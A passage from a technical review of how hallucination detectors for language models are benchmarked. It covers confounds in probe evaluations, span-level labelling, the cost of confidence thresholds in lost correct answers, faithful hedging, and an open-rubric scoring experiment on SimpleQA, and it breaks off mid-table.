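| Text only | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | – | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| Activation variance | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

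The best evidence for inflation comes from the fourth step, in which DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval dropped from 0.96 to 0.62 when Llama wrote the answers. Some of that drop may instead have occurred because a model's own mistakes are harder to spot than ones ChatGPT was asked to write. The paper also doesn't explain how the new answers were labeled.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report inflation of "up to 0.43" across four of the six datasets, but none of the paper's before-and-after comparisons shows a difference that large. The only matching number is for MedHallu, where combining four detectors raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.979, but that compares two detectors on the same prewritten answers. The largest drop they measured is 0.34, for one detector on one dataset.

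They also conclude that most established detectors collapse to near chance once the artifact is gone, but most were already near chance with it present. On HaluEval, where the artifact is strongest, 15 of the 22 methods scored 0.58 or less with the prewritten answers. These low scores may partly reflect how this study ran the methods. SelfCheckGPT, the repeated-sampling method, scored below chance on HaluEval here, but *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% accuracy for it on the same benchmark using commercial models.

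Individual numbers in PARALLAX also warrant caution. DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results, 0.89 in the verification results and 0.40 in the transfer results. The paper attributes activation variance's AUROC of 0.27 on TruthfulQA to the model repeating myths consistently, which is a known weakness of agreement methods. But a probe trained on labelled answers should have learned that low variance went with falsehood on that dataset.

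### Whether the "live" datasets are live

The result that held up best under the controls is the 0.91 that DRIFT and SAPLMA both reached on HaluBench. Each averaged 0.88 across the twelve models, so the result was not specific to Llama. But Ravi and colleagues assembled HaluBench's roughly 15,000 examples from six sources, and only about 900 of them, taken from RAGTruth, are answers that a model gave to an ordinary request. Another 10,000 come from HaluEval. The remaining 4,000 come from four question sets, where half the answers are the original references and half are versions that GPT-4o altered slightly to contradict the document.

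Hussain and Kantarcioglu base none of their conclusions on their HaluEval results, but two-thirds of HaluBench comes from HaluEval. Their text-only score on HaluBench was 0.77, higher than on two of the datasets they classed as teacher-forced, although a diagram in the paper shows it as about 0.50. The overlap between HaluEval and HaluBench probably also explains why a DRIFT probe trained on HaluEval scored 0.73 on HaluBench, its best result on any dataset.

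The 0.91 figure shows that a model's activations contain enough information to separate reference answers from altered ones. That information could be knowledge of the facts, a mismatch with the supplied document, or differences in wording. The figure does not measure how well these probes would catch a model's own errors.

RAGTruth is closer to real use. It covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant passages and a model answers from them. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 18,000 such answers from six models and paid trained annotators to mark the unsupported parts. However, none of those six models is among the twelve in PARALLAX, and the labels apply only to the original answers. A probe on Llama 3.3 therefore has to be tested on another model's text, fed in by teacher forcing, so RAGTruth, like the other "live" dataset, does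 not test a model on its own output.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their own results include two exceptions. A probe called PRISM scored 0.39, and activation variance scored 0.78. They call the benchmark unsolved and do not discuss the 0.78, which would be a clear success. Modest skill could also easily go unnoticed, because holding out a fifth of 500 answers leaves about 100, and with so few a detector with no skill would usually score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62.

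Two features of RAGTruth may make it especially hard for these probes. Its answers average 131 words, and the unsupported part is often only a few words long. DRIFT averages activations over the whole answer, which would dilute the signal from a short error. The annotators also marked true statements as hallucinations if the passages did not contain them, and a model may show no sign of uncertainty when it processes a true statement it learned well in training.

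Detectors that compare the answer with the passages do better. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on RAGTruth's question-answering data and reached an F1 of 0.67. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations) with recall (the share of hallucinations that the detector flags). Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.30, so hallucinations in RAGTruth can be detected, though not reliably.

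Probes can also work on answers the model itself wrote, for which Obeso and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.90. They found that probes trained on one model could detect hallucinations in other models' text as well, so text from another model does not by itself make a probe fail. The problem arises when the true and false answers in a test come from different sources.

Even when a benchmark uses a model's own answers, the questions can give the label away. If a model gets nearly every question about minor politicians wrong, a detector can learn to flag the topic without using the answer. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) estimated how much of detectors' performance comes from the question alone, and concluded that existing methods rely heavily on the question. In chains of reasoning, the stated final answer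 can also give the label away. The detector in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) removes the lines that state it and scores only the remaining reasoning.

### Seven properties of a good benchmark

Chen and colleagues, at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, list seven properties that a detection benchmark should have:

- hallucinations that arise naturally
- test labels that people have verified
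- long source documents
- training labels with realistic errors
- both contradictions of the source and additions to it
- answers from several models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 existing benchmarks reviewed has all seven properties, but RAGTruth and one part of a dataset called Dolly lack only realistic errors in training labels. That property helps developers study training on imperfect data, but a benchmark can test a finished detector fairly without it.

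The same fine-tuning detected planted errors far better than natural hallucinations. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where the errors are planted, using text alone. It reached only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, a benchmark of natural answers that Chen and colleagues built. Part of the gap comes from the share of hallucinations in each dataset. Flagging every answer scores 0.67 on HaluEval, where half the answers are false, and about 0.52 on TRIVIA+, where 35% are. Even so, the detector beat that baseline by about 0.33 on HaluEval and only about 0.14 on TRIVIA+.

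TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers and source documents of up to 94,000 characters. All six detectors had a lower F1 on documents over 5,000 characters than on those under 1,000. The drop ranged from 0.09 to 0.23 and was smallest for a plain LLM judge. People also find long documents hard, and individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues combined several votes per sentence. They also chose questions where one model's answer shared few words with the reference, to find more hallucinations for the same annotation budget. This may leave out subtle errors, though detectors' AUROCs differed by no more than 0.05 between levels of word overlap.

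Training on wrong labels lowered the fine-tuned detector's F1 only slightly, from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. Random errors hurt about as much as realistic ones, contrary to a statement early in the paper that only realistic errors do significant damage. Wrong labels in the test set affected scores more. An LLM judge with three worked examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.69 on the human labels but 0.93 on labels from an LLM. The labeller was apparently the same model with nearly the same prompt, so the two made the same mistakes.

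### Training on the test's own source

A detector can also gain an advantage by training on data from the same source as the test. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six human-annotated datasets into a benchmark of 6,461 examples in which detectors have to locate the hallucinated words. The paper compares a Llama 2 13B model fine-tuned on RAGTruth's training data with GPT-5-mini, which was given only a prompt. The table gives F1 scores for the benchmark's summary and question-answering sections.

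| Test data | Fine-tuned on RAGTruth | Prompted GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries | 0.835 | 0.541 |
| FaithBench summaries | 0.323 | 0.387 |
| Older summaries (Zhou) | 0.357 | 0.514 |
| RAGTruth questions | 0.865 | 0.603 |
| FAVABench questions | 0.327 | 0.260 |
| Mu-SHROOM questions | 0.435 | 0.642 |

The fine-tuned detector leads GPT-5-mini by almost 0.3 on data from the same source as its training data, but trails it on three of the other four sets. It still comes first on the whole benchmark, 0.518 to 0.498, because that score averages six tasks, two of which use only RAGTruth data. Without those two, GPT-5-mini leads 0.46 to 0.40.

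Fine-tuned detectors transfer poorly partly because they learn the hallucination rate of their training data. About 3% of the words in RAGTruth's summaries are hallucinated, compared with 47% in the Zhou summaries, most of which come from systems older than today's language models. The RAGTruth detector still predicted low rates on the Zhou summaries. Another detector, PsiloQA, was trained on examples of which 96% contained hallucinations, and it flagged so much of RAGTruth's question-answering data that its F1 was 0.07.

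A detector may transfer better to answers from a new model than to a new task. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a detector trained only on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics answers also worked on mathematics answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B, but its results on programming tasks led the researchers to call for broader training data.

### Labels for answers, claims and spans

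Scores from different benchmarks may also differ because the labels cover different units of text. Some benchmarks label the whole answer, others each claim, and others the exact span of words that is wrong. Suppose an answer contains one false phrase of four words, and a detector flags the 16-word sentence around it. If the label covers the whole answer, the detector is right. If the labels cover words, the detector catches all four false words but also flags 12 correct ones, so its F1 is 0.40. If the labels cover claims, the result depends on how the sentence is divided into claims.

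Belikova and Rykov construct an example in which a single prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00 on benchmarks that all count as span-level. The score depends on whether the labels mark characters, words, names or sentences, and on how the metric treats partial matches.

Annotators also disagree about where a hallucinated span starts and ends. The two annotators of each RAGTruth answer agreed 91.8% of the time on whole answers but only 78.8% on spans. Belikova and Rykov took a dataset with many annotators per answer and scored each annotator against the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.29 when boundaries had to match exactly and 0.65 when overlapping characters earned credit. A detector as good as a human annotator could therefore look poor under exact matching and fair under character overlap.

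Belikova and Rykov propose a metric that gives credit for any flagged span inside a marked one, so that a detector isn't penalized for flagging only the wrong word within a longer marked span. The metric is easy to game, because flagging a single character in each marked span earns a perfect score while covering about 3% of the marked text. They advise reporting it alongside a measure of overlap.

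Low span scores can also reflect bad labels. GPT-5-mini entirely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked spans in SHAM-Bench. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to classify these misses by cause, and it attributed 64% to annotator errors, though no person checked its classifications.

A researcher can compare a detector that flags spans with one that judges whole answers by turning the flagged spans into a verdict on each answer, for instance by counting an answer as suspect if it contains any flagged span. The comparison has to use whole answers because a verdict on a whole answer doesn't show where the error is, and finding it would take another method.

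## A well-calibrated score that still costs half the correct answers

Even when the labels are right and the benchmark contains no clues to them, a detector's score doesn't show how many correct answers a company will lose by using it. Yona and colleagues, who estimated this loss in May 2026, argue that models have improved on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, and much less by recognising better which facts they lack. If so, anyone who wants few false statements has to withhold many correct answers too, even when the model's confidence is well calibrated. The researchers call this loss the "utility tax".

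### Why calibration doesn't separate right from wrong

If 60% of answers are right, giving every answer a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't rank them. Any calibrated score has the same problem among answers that share a value. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.6, 60 are right, but the score doesn't show which, so withholding all 100 loses 60 correct answers to avoid 40 wrong ones. A calibrated score therefore separates right answers from wrong ones well only if most of its values are close to 0 or 1.

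ffrench-Constant and colleagues' ConfidenceBench results show how a combined measure can hide this. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A model with accuracy p that reported p as its confidence on every question would score p(1 − p), which is 0.182 for Opus (76.0% correct) and 0.143 for Gemini (82.7% correct). Opus's actual score was 0.079 lower than this and Gemini's only 0.040 lower, so more of Gemini's good score comes from answering more questions correctly. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.213, no better than the 0.212 it would have earned with constant confidence.

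*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports the reverse for a model called Microsoft-Decision-1, which was badly overconfident (ECE 0.33) but still had an AUROC of 0.81.

### The simulation

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for the correct answers from Beta(1.8, 1.0), which leans towards high values, and scores for the wrong answers from Beta(1.0, 1.3), which leans towards low values. The two distributions overlap heavily. The researchers then recalibrated the scores to closely match the actual share of correct answers. The AUROC was 0.71. Raising the threshold until the error rate fell from 25% to 5% discarded 52% of the correct answers.

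They designed the simulation to resemble results from *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025). The team at Apple sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were well calibrated by this measure. If a base model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, moving some of that probability elsewhere would make it better at predicting text. Training should therefore remove the error, provided the model can anticipate its answer before writing it. Calibration broke down after the reinforcement learning that helps turn base models into chatbots, and also when models wrote out their reasoning first. So the simulation loses correct answers even under favourable assumptions about calibration.

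A short calculation gives almost the same figure. Assume that the scores of wrong answers are normally distributed with mean 0 and those of correct answers with mean d, both with a standard deviation of 1. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

1. The difference between a random correct answer's score and a random wrong answer's score has mean d and standard deviation √2. The chance that it is positive is AUROC = Φ(d/√2), so an AUROC of 0.71 means that d is about 0.78.
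2. Wrong answers start at 25% of all questions and have to fall to 5%, so the system can keep one wrong answer in five. The threshold t has to satisfy Φ(−t) = 0.20, which makes t about 0.84.
3. The share of correct answers above the threshold is Φ(d − t) = Φ(−0.06), or about 48%. The system withholds the other 52%.

### Five percent of what?

Step 2 counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. Yona and colleagues do the same, as their appendix confirms, so their "error rate" is the overall error rate, not the risk.

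The choice makes a large difference. Given 1,000 questions, the system in the calculation answers 357 correctly and 50 incorrectly. The wrong answers are 5% of the questions but 12% of the answers users see, so if a company promised its users "5% errors" on this basis, they would see more than twice that rate.

To get the risk itself down to 5%, t has to rise to about 2.37. The system then gives about 42 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, so it loses 94% of the correct answers. The table shows the same calculation for better detectors.

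| AUROC | Correct answers lost when 5% of all questions get a wrong answer | Risk at that point | Correct answers lost when risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 12% | 94% |
| 0.85 | 27% | 8% | 46% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 7% | 11% |

The paper reports a loss of about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, close to the 27% here. It also reports a loss under 5% from 0.95 upwards, which is slightly optimistic because with normal distributions the loss falls to 5% only at about 0.96.

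Withholding 80% of the answers at random would also cut the overall error rate from 25% to 5%, but it would lose 80% of the correct answers. The detector reduces that loss to 52%.

These losses depend on the shape of the score distributions as well as the AUROC. For example, one detector could identify 42% of the correct answers with certainty and give every other answer the same score, while another could identify 42% of the wrong answers with certainty and give the rest the same score. Both would have an AUROC of 0.42 + 0.58/2 = 0.71, the same as in the simulation.

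| Detector with AUROC 0.71 | Correct answers lost when 5% of all questions get a wrong answer | Correct answers lost when risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal distributions | 52% | 94% |
| Recognises 42% of correct answers | 46% | 54% |
| Recognises 42% of wrong answers | 66% | Impossible (risk stays at 16%) |

For a cautious user, the detector that can reliably identify some of the correct answers is far more useful than one would guess from its AUROC. Yona and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish the whole curve of correct answers against errors instead of relying on AUROC or ECE. A new method should then give more correct answers than the old one at the same error rate. They also recommend testing whether an intervention has side effects on other abilities.

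### AUROC values in the literature

An AUROC of 0.71 is near the low end of the range that Yona and colleagues found when they reviewed published results. They concluded that AUROC mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Their sources include the 0.79 average for semantic entropy from Farquhar and colleagues, a medical study in which GPT-4 reached at most 0.79, and the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* by Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025).

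In the survey, scores varied widely by task. Methods scored only about 0.64 to 0.72 on claims from biographies written by GPT-4o-mini. The same model's answers to trivia questions were easier to rank, with scores up to 0.85, and on school mathematics a method that has several models check the answer reached 0.93. A probe on Llama 3 8B scored 0.85 on trivia but 0.65 on biographies. Yona and colleagues consider the biographies the closest match to the rare facts that interest them, so by their own argument 0.85 is optimistic for such facts.

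However, the range summarizes published results and does not establish an upper limit on how well detectors can do. Obeso and colleagues' best probe had already reached 0.90 on long texts. Even so, when they used such a probe on SimpleQA, the model lost a large share of its correct answers, which is direct evidence of the utility tax in a real model.

A fixed target error rate is also harder to reach when the starting error rate is higher, and on difficult questions models start well above 25%.

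### The plot of SimpleQA Verified

Yona and colleagues take their evidence on widely used models from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's question set. To make it, Haas, Yona and colleagues (*SimpleQA Verified*, 2025) cut the original 4,326 questions to 1,000. They removed questions that shared a source or closely resembled each other, including most of the 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They also excluded sources whose publishers restrict AI crawling, balanced the topics and types of answer, and dropped questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly. They checked the reference answers against several sources and gave numerical answers an acceptable range.

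Haas and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 without search tools, because the models get nearly everything right when they can search. The table shows results for five of them, with risk and overall error rate calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Coverage | Correct, as a share of all questions | Risk | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 44.1% | 43.6% |
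| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 50.9% | 46.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 34.4% | 64.5% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5% | 19.2% | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.9% | 12.5% | 63.1% | 21.4% |

Yona and colleagues plot each model's accuracy on the questions it attempts against its accuracy on all questions. Most models lie near the diagonal because they answer almost everything. Models that often abstain lie to the left, with fewer correct answers overall. The top right corner, where a model would answer nearly everything correctly, is empty, which the paper attributes to weak discrimination.

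The empty corner is weak evidence for that, because reaching it takes knowledge as well as discrimination, and the question writers had removed questions that were easy for leading models. The empty top left is stronger evidence. A model that could answer only 19% of the questions correctly, but could identify which ones, would answer only those and have zero risk. Claude Opus 4 answered 35.5% of the questions and got nearly half of those answers wrong. No model in the test had a risk below 44%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which hardly ever abstained, had the lowest.

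This still doesn't measure how well a detector could work on these models. Each model appears at a single operating point chosen by its developer, and its activations might contain a better signal of its errors than its decisions to abstain. As a rough estimate from the normal distributions, reducing Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall error rate from 43.6% to 5% would lose about 66% of its correct answers with a detector whose AUROC is 0.71, and about 40% with one whose AUROC is 0.85.

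### Whether the figures hold for newer models

Most of these AUROC values come from models that are old by late-2026 standards. Farquhar and colleagues used Llama 2, Falcon and early Mistral models for their average. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), the largest newer collection, tested 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions in March and April 2026 and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. AUROC ranged from 0.50 for a very small model to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.77 and GPT-5.4 only 0.65. Newer models did not exceed the older range, at least with stated confidence. The format probably lowers the scores somewhat, because a model can guess right without knowing the answer, and Cacioli's prompt did not ask for reasoning first.

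His data also bear on the claim that models have improved by learning facts and not by recognising their limits. He took questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70, and looked at how its successor answered them. The results for Google's Gemma 4 31B fit the claim. It correctly answered 83% of the 321 questions its predecessor had got confidently wrong, but was almost as confident as before on the rest. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77 mainly because the confident errors had disappeared. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of the 80 confident errors of Opus 4.1, but its average confidence on those it still got wrong fell from 89 to 81. This real but modest gain in recognising errors raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.80. The two later versions in the study, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, stayed at about that level.

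Evidence on later models is less complete. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top confidence band. In one condition, its stated confidence averaged 98.5% on 123 such answers, of which 83% were right. Confidence that hardly varies is of little use for ranking answers, much like the constant 0.6. Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely.

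It also matters whether a model gives its confidence before or after answering. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.50 when given before solving them and 0.79 when given afterwards. For factual recall, asking afterwards helped only modestly, presumably because writing down a half-remembered date gives a model little new information.

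Newer models also make fewer mistakes, which can leave too few to study. The rheumatology study could not estimate an AUROC for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna on its exam questions because they got so few wrong. Fewer mistakes also reduce the utility tax. At an AUROC of 0.71, a model that starts with a 10% error rate instead of 25% must withhold 22% of its correct answers to reach 5%. At 0.85, it must withhold 7%. The 52% figure is therefore out of date for questions the latest models usually answer correctly, even if their discrimination has not improved. The argument still applies to obscure facts, and AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, provides more recent measurements.

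### Hedging instead of withholding

*Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) states that a filter that only withholds answers can never increase the number of correct ones. Yona and colleagues propose keeping the doubtful answers and wording them as doubtful. In their example, a model with 60% confidence in a set of answers gives them all with a suitable hedge instead of withholding them, so the user receives the 60% that are right.

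They call this "faithful uncertainty" and define it by comparing the wording with the model's own consistency. A researcher samples k further answers to the question and counts how many contradict the answer A:

confidence(A) = 1 − (number of contradicting samples)/k

An LLM judge then estimates, from the wording alone, how likely a reader would think A is. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between this estimate and the share of samples that don't contradict A, averaged over the claims in the response. If four of ten samples contradict "1961" and the wording suggests 90% certainty, faithfulness is 1 − |0.9 − 0.6| = 0.7.

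This target is easier to reach than truth because it depends only on the model's own samples. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) offers some support. It found that a model's reported confidence predicts whether the model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. But by this definition, a model that repeats the same misconception in every sample should state it with full confidence. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix.

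Their paper argues that hedging removes the trade-off between errors and usefulness. This is partly true by definition, since they count only unhedged errors as hallucinations. A hedge based on the model's confidence contains no more information than the confidence score, so a user who can tolerate only 5% errors must still ignore the same doubtful answers. The practical gain is that the user, rather than the operator, decides which answers to ignore. An answer that is 60% likely to be right is useful to someone looking for a lead to check, but not to someone filling in a prescription.

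Yona and colleagues point out that hedging every answer equally would not help, but the score they recommend for measuring faithfulness does not rule it out. The score averages faithfulness evenly over all levels of confidence. According to the paper, a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets 0.5, and current leading models get 0.5 to 0.7. By the paper's own formula, a model gets 0.5 if it always sounds completely certain, but a model that worded every answer as a coin toss would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75, higher than the leading models. Researchers who use this score should also check that the hedges distinguish between answers, for example by computing their AUROC.

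Models' spontaneous hedges do badly on that check. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and the AUROC of hedging was only 0.56. When a question left out something essential, such as which person it was about, only 27 of 471 answers mentioned the gap or the assumption the model had made.

Training could make hedges more frequent without making them more informative. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn simple rules, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Fixed training examples can also teach a model to express false doubt, by training it to say "I don't know" about facts it does know. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model trained on Classical Chinese expressed uncertainty more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than on unfamiliar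 ones (3.5%). The model had copied officials in the old texts, who often begin with a formula such as "This foolish minister does not know" and then answer confidently. The evidence comes from seven snapshots of one training run, so it is only suggestive.

A developer can rewrite a model's answers to match a separate confidence score instead of relying on the model's own wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) did this, and the strength of the final wording followed the score closely, with a rank correlation above 0.9. The reliability of the hedges then depends on the score. In that study, semantic uncertainty and token probabilities both ranked answers better than the models' original wording did.

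Hedges also work only if readers respond to them sensibly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with people working alongside an AI. When the researchers hedged every incorrect statement and no correct ones, acceptance of incorrect statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct ones barely changed. When they based hedges on the model's own uncertainty, 69% of the hedges fell on errors. Acceptance of hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of hedged correct statements fell further, from 87% to 49%, and acceptance of unhedged errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. The effects of these imperfect hedges were not statistically significant, so their sizes are uncertain. If they are real, hedges lead readers to reject correct answers, much as a threshold discards them.

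Standard tests give developers little reason to try any of this. SimpleQA Verified, like the original, gives no credit for hedging a wrong answer, and counts a response as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one.

### Better probes, and users who want a straight answer

Some researchers think the discrimination gap reflects poor detectors more than a lack of information. They argue that models do represent whether a statement is true, and that better probes will find the signal. Yona and colleagues reply that the search is worthwhile but assumes that one representation of truth covers all obscure facts. They doubt this because probes often fail on new kinds of question and because models make some errors with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment that trained models to report their own misbehaviour. The models learned to report deliberate safety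 violations, but the training did not carry over to hallucinations.

Results on probes are mixed. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe that averaged an AUROC of 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and it did worse on data unlike its training set. But the probe of Obeso and colleagues clearly beat semantic entropy, so activations can contain information about errors that repeated sampling misses. Yona and colleagues also cite mathematical proofs that models can't avoid hallucination altogether, but those proofs don't set a maximum AUROC for ordinary factual questions. They call their claim that the gap may be fundamental a conjecture, and a probe that reached 0.95 on rare facts would largely refute it.

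Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers, which may be one reason developers train models to sound sure. Constant hedging is tiresome and can look like incompetence. The paper replies that the proposal covers factual questions, not creative work, and that a hedge can be as small as a flag on one date or one line of code. These limits would make hedges less annoying, but a developer whose users reward confident answers would still have a commercial reason to leave them out.

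## Telling the model what a wrong answer costs: the open-rubric experiment

Most benchmarks give developers another reason to leave doubt out of answers. A correct answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, so "I don't know" scores the same as a false statement. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring helps hallucinations persist, because developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, and a model that guesses outscores one that answers "I don't know". They posted the argument as a preprint in September 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026, with an experiment. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the prompt, which they call an "open rubric". With a closed rubric, the prompt contains only the question.

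### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Let p be the chance that a model's best guess is right. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores 0, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. OpenAI gives the example of an unknown birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would score about 10 points, compared with 0 for one that always abstains, but it would also state about 3,640 false birthdays.

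The formal proof holds whatever the model believes about which answers the grader will accept. If the list of possible answers is finite and the grader accepts at least one of them, the chances of acceptance add up to at least 1. So at least one answer has a chance above zero, and giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to models that search the web, as the preprint from OpenAI points out. When a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

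Now deduct L points for each wrong answer. Answering beats abstaining when its expected score is above zero:

p − L(1 − p) > 0

p(1 + L) > L

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, a misprint that would make the threshold 67%.) Awarding t points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, because guessing then earns p points on average and abstaining earns t.

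Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the SAT, an American university entrance test, used to have them. Kalai and colleagues propose also telling the model the penalty, for two reasons. First, any unstated penalty is partly arbitrary, because the right one depends on the situation. A made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for an elevator. Second, a higher penalty calls for more abstention, so a model that isn't told the penalty can't be best at every penalty unless it is always right. If the prompt states the penalty, one model can adjust to all of them.

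### Benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining

The researchers reviewed ten benchmarks that influential leaderboards used in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations. A partly made-up answer can therefore score higher than "I don't know". Four of the ten benchmarks use LLM judges, which sometimes accept wrong answers, and this further raises the score a model can expect from bluffing.

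Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but a model could get a perfect score of zero by answering every question wrongly with 0% confidence.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and some scores already penalise errors, such as the AA-Omniscience index from Artificial Analysis and a "net score" from Anthropic that deducts one point per wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more specialised tests like these will change much while accuracy remains the dominant measure everywhere else. They want the main benchmarks to state a penalty for wrong answers and apply it.

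Scoring can explain why hallucinations persist, but they begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model generates errors at this stage at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn, so if 20% of birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination still isn't inevitable in a finished product, because further training can teach a model to abstain.

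### Two samples and a consistency check

The experiment tested whether a simple way of reducing hallucination would look worthwhile under each kind of scoring. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put every SimpleQA question to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. (The guide to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2, so the exact version is uncertain.) The mitigation had three steps:

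1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model reads both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

This is a minimal version of the agreement methods, with two samples instead of ten and no threshold to adjust. The baseline was the average score of the same two answers, so sampling luck affected both sides of the comparison equally.

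In the open-rubric runs, the prompt told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below t, and that abstaining would earn t points. For L = 0, it told the model never to abstain. All scores in the table are on the penalty scale, where a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. Each cell gives the score without the mitigation, then the score with it.

| Model | Unstated, L = 0 | Unstated, L = 1 | Stated, L = 0 | Stated, L = 1 |
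|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the rule is unstated and there is no penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the mitigation lowers it by 3 to 13 points for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the mitigation, but it raises every score in the other three columns. All the differences are statistically significant, though those for stated L = 0 are only 1 or 2 points.

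### Errors removed for each correct answer lost

The two unstated columns are enough to work out how many answers were right and wrong. The model never saw a penalty in these runs, so the researchers scored the same answers at each value of L. The score at L = 0 is the share of right answers, and the score at L = 1 is the share right minus the share wrong. For GPT-5 without the mitigation, the share wrong is therefore 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44, and the remaining 7% are abstentions. The table gives the results per 100 questions, before and after the mitigation.

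| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Errors removed per correct answer lost | Same ratio if withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
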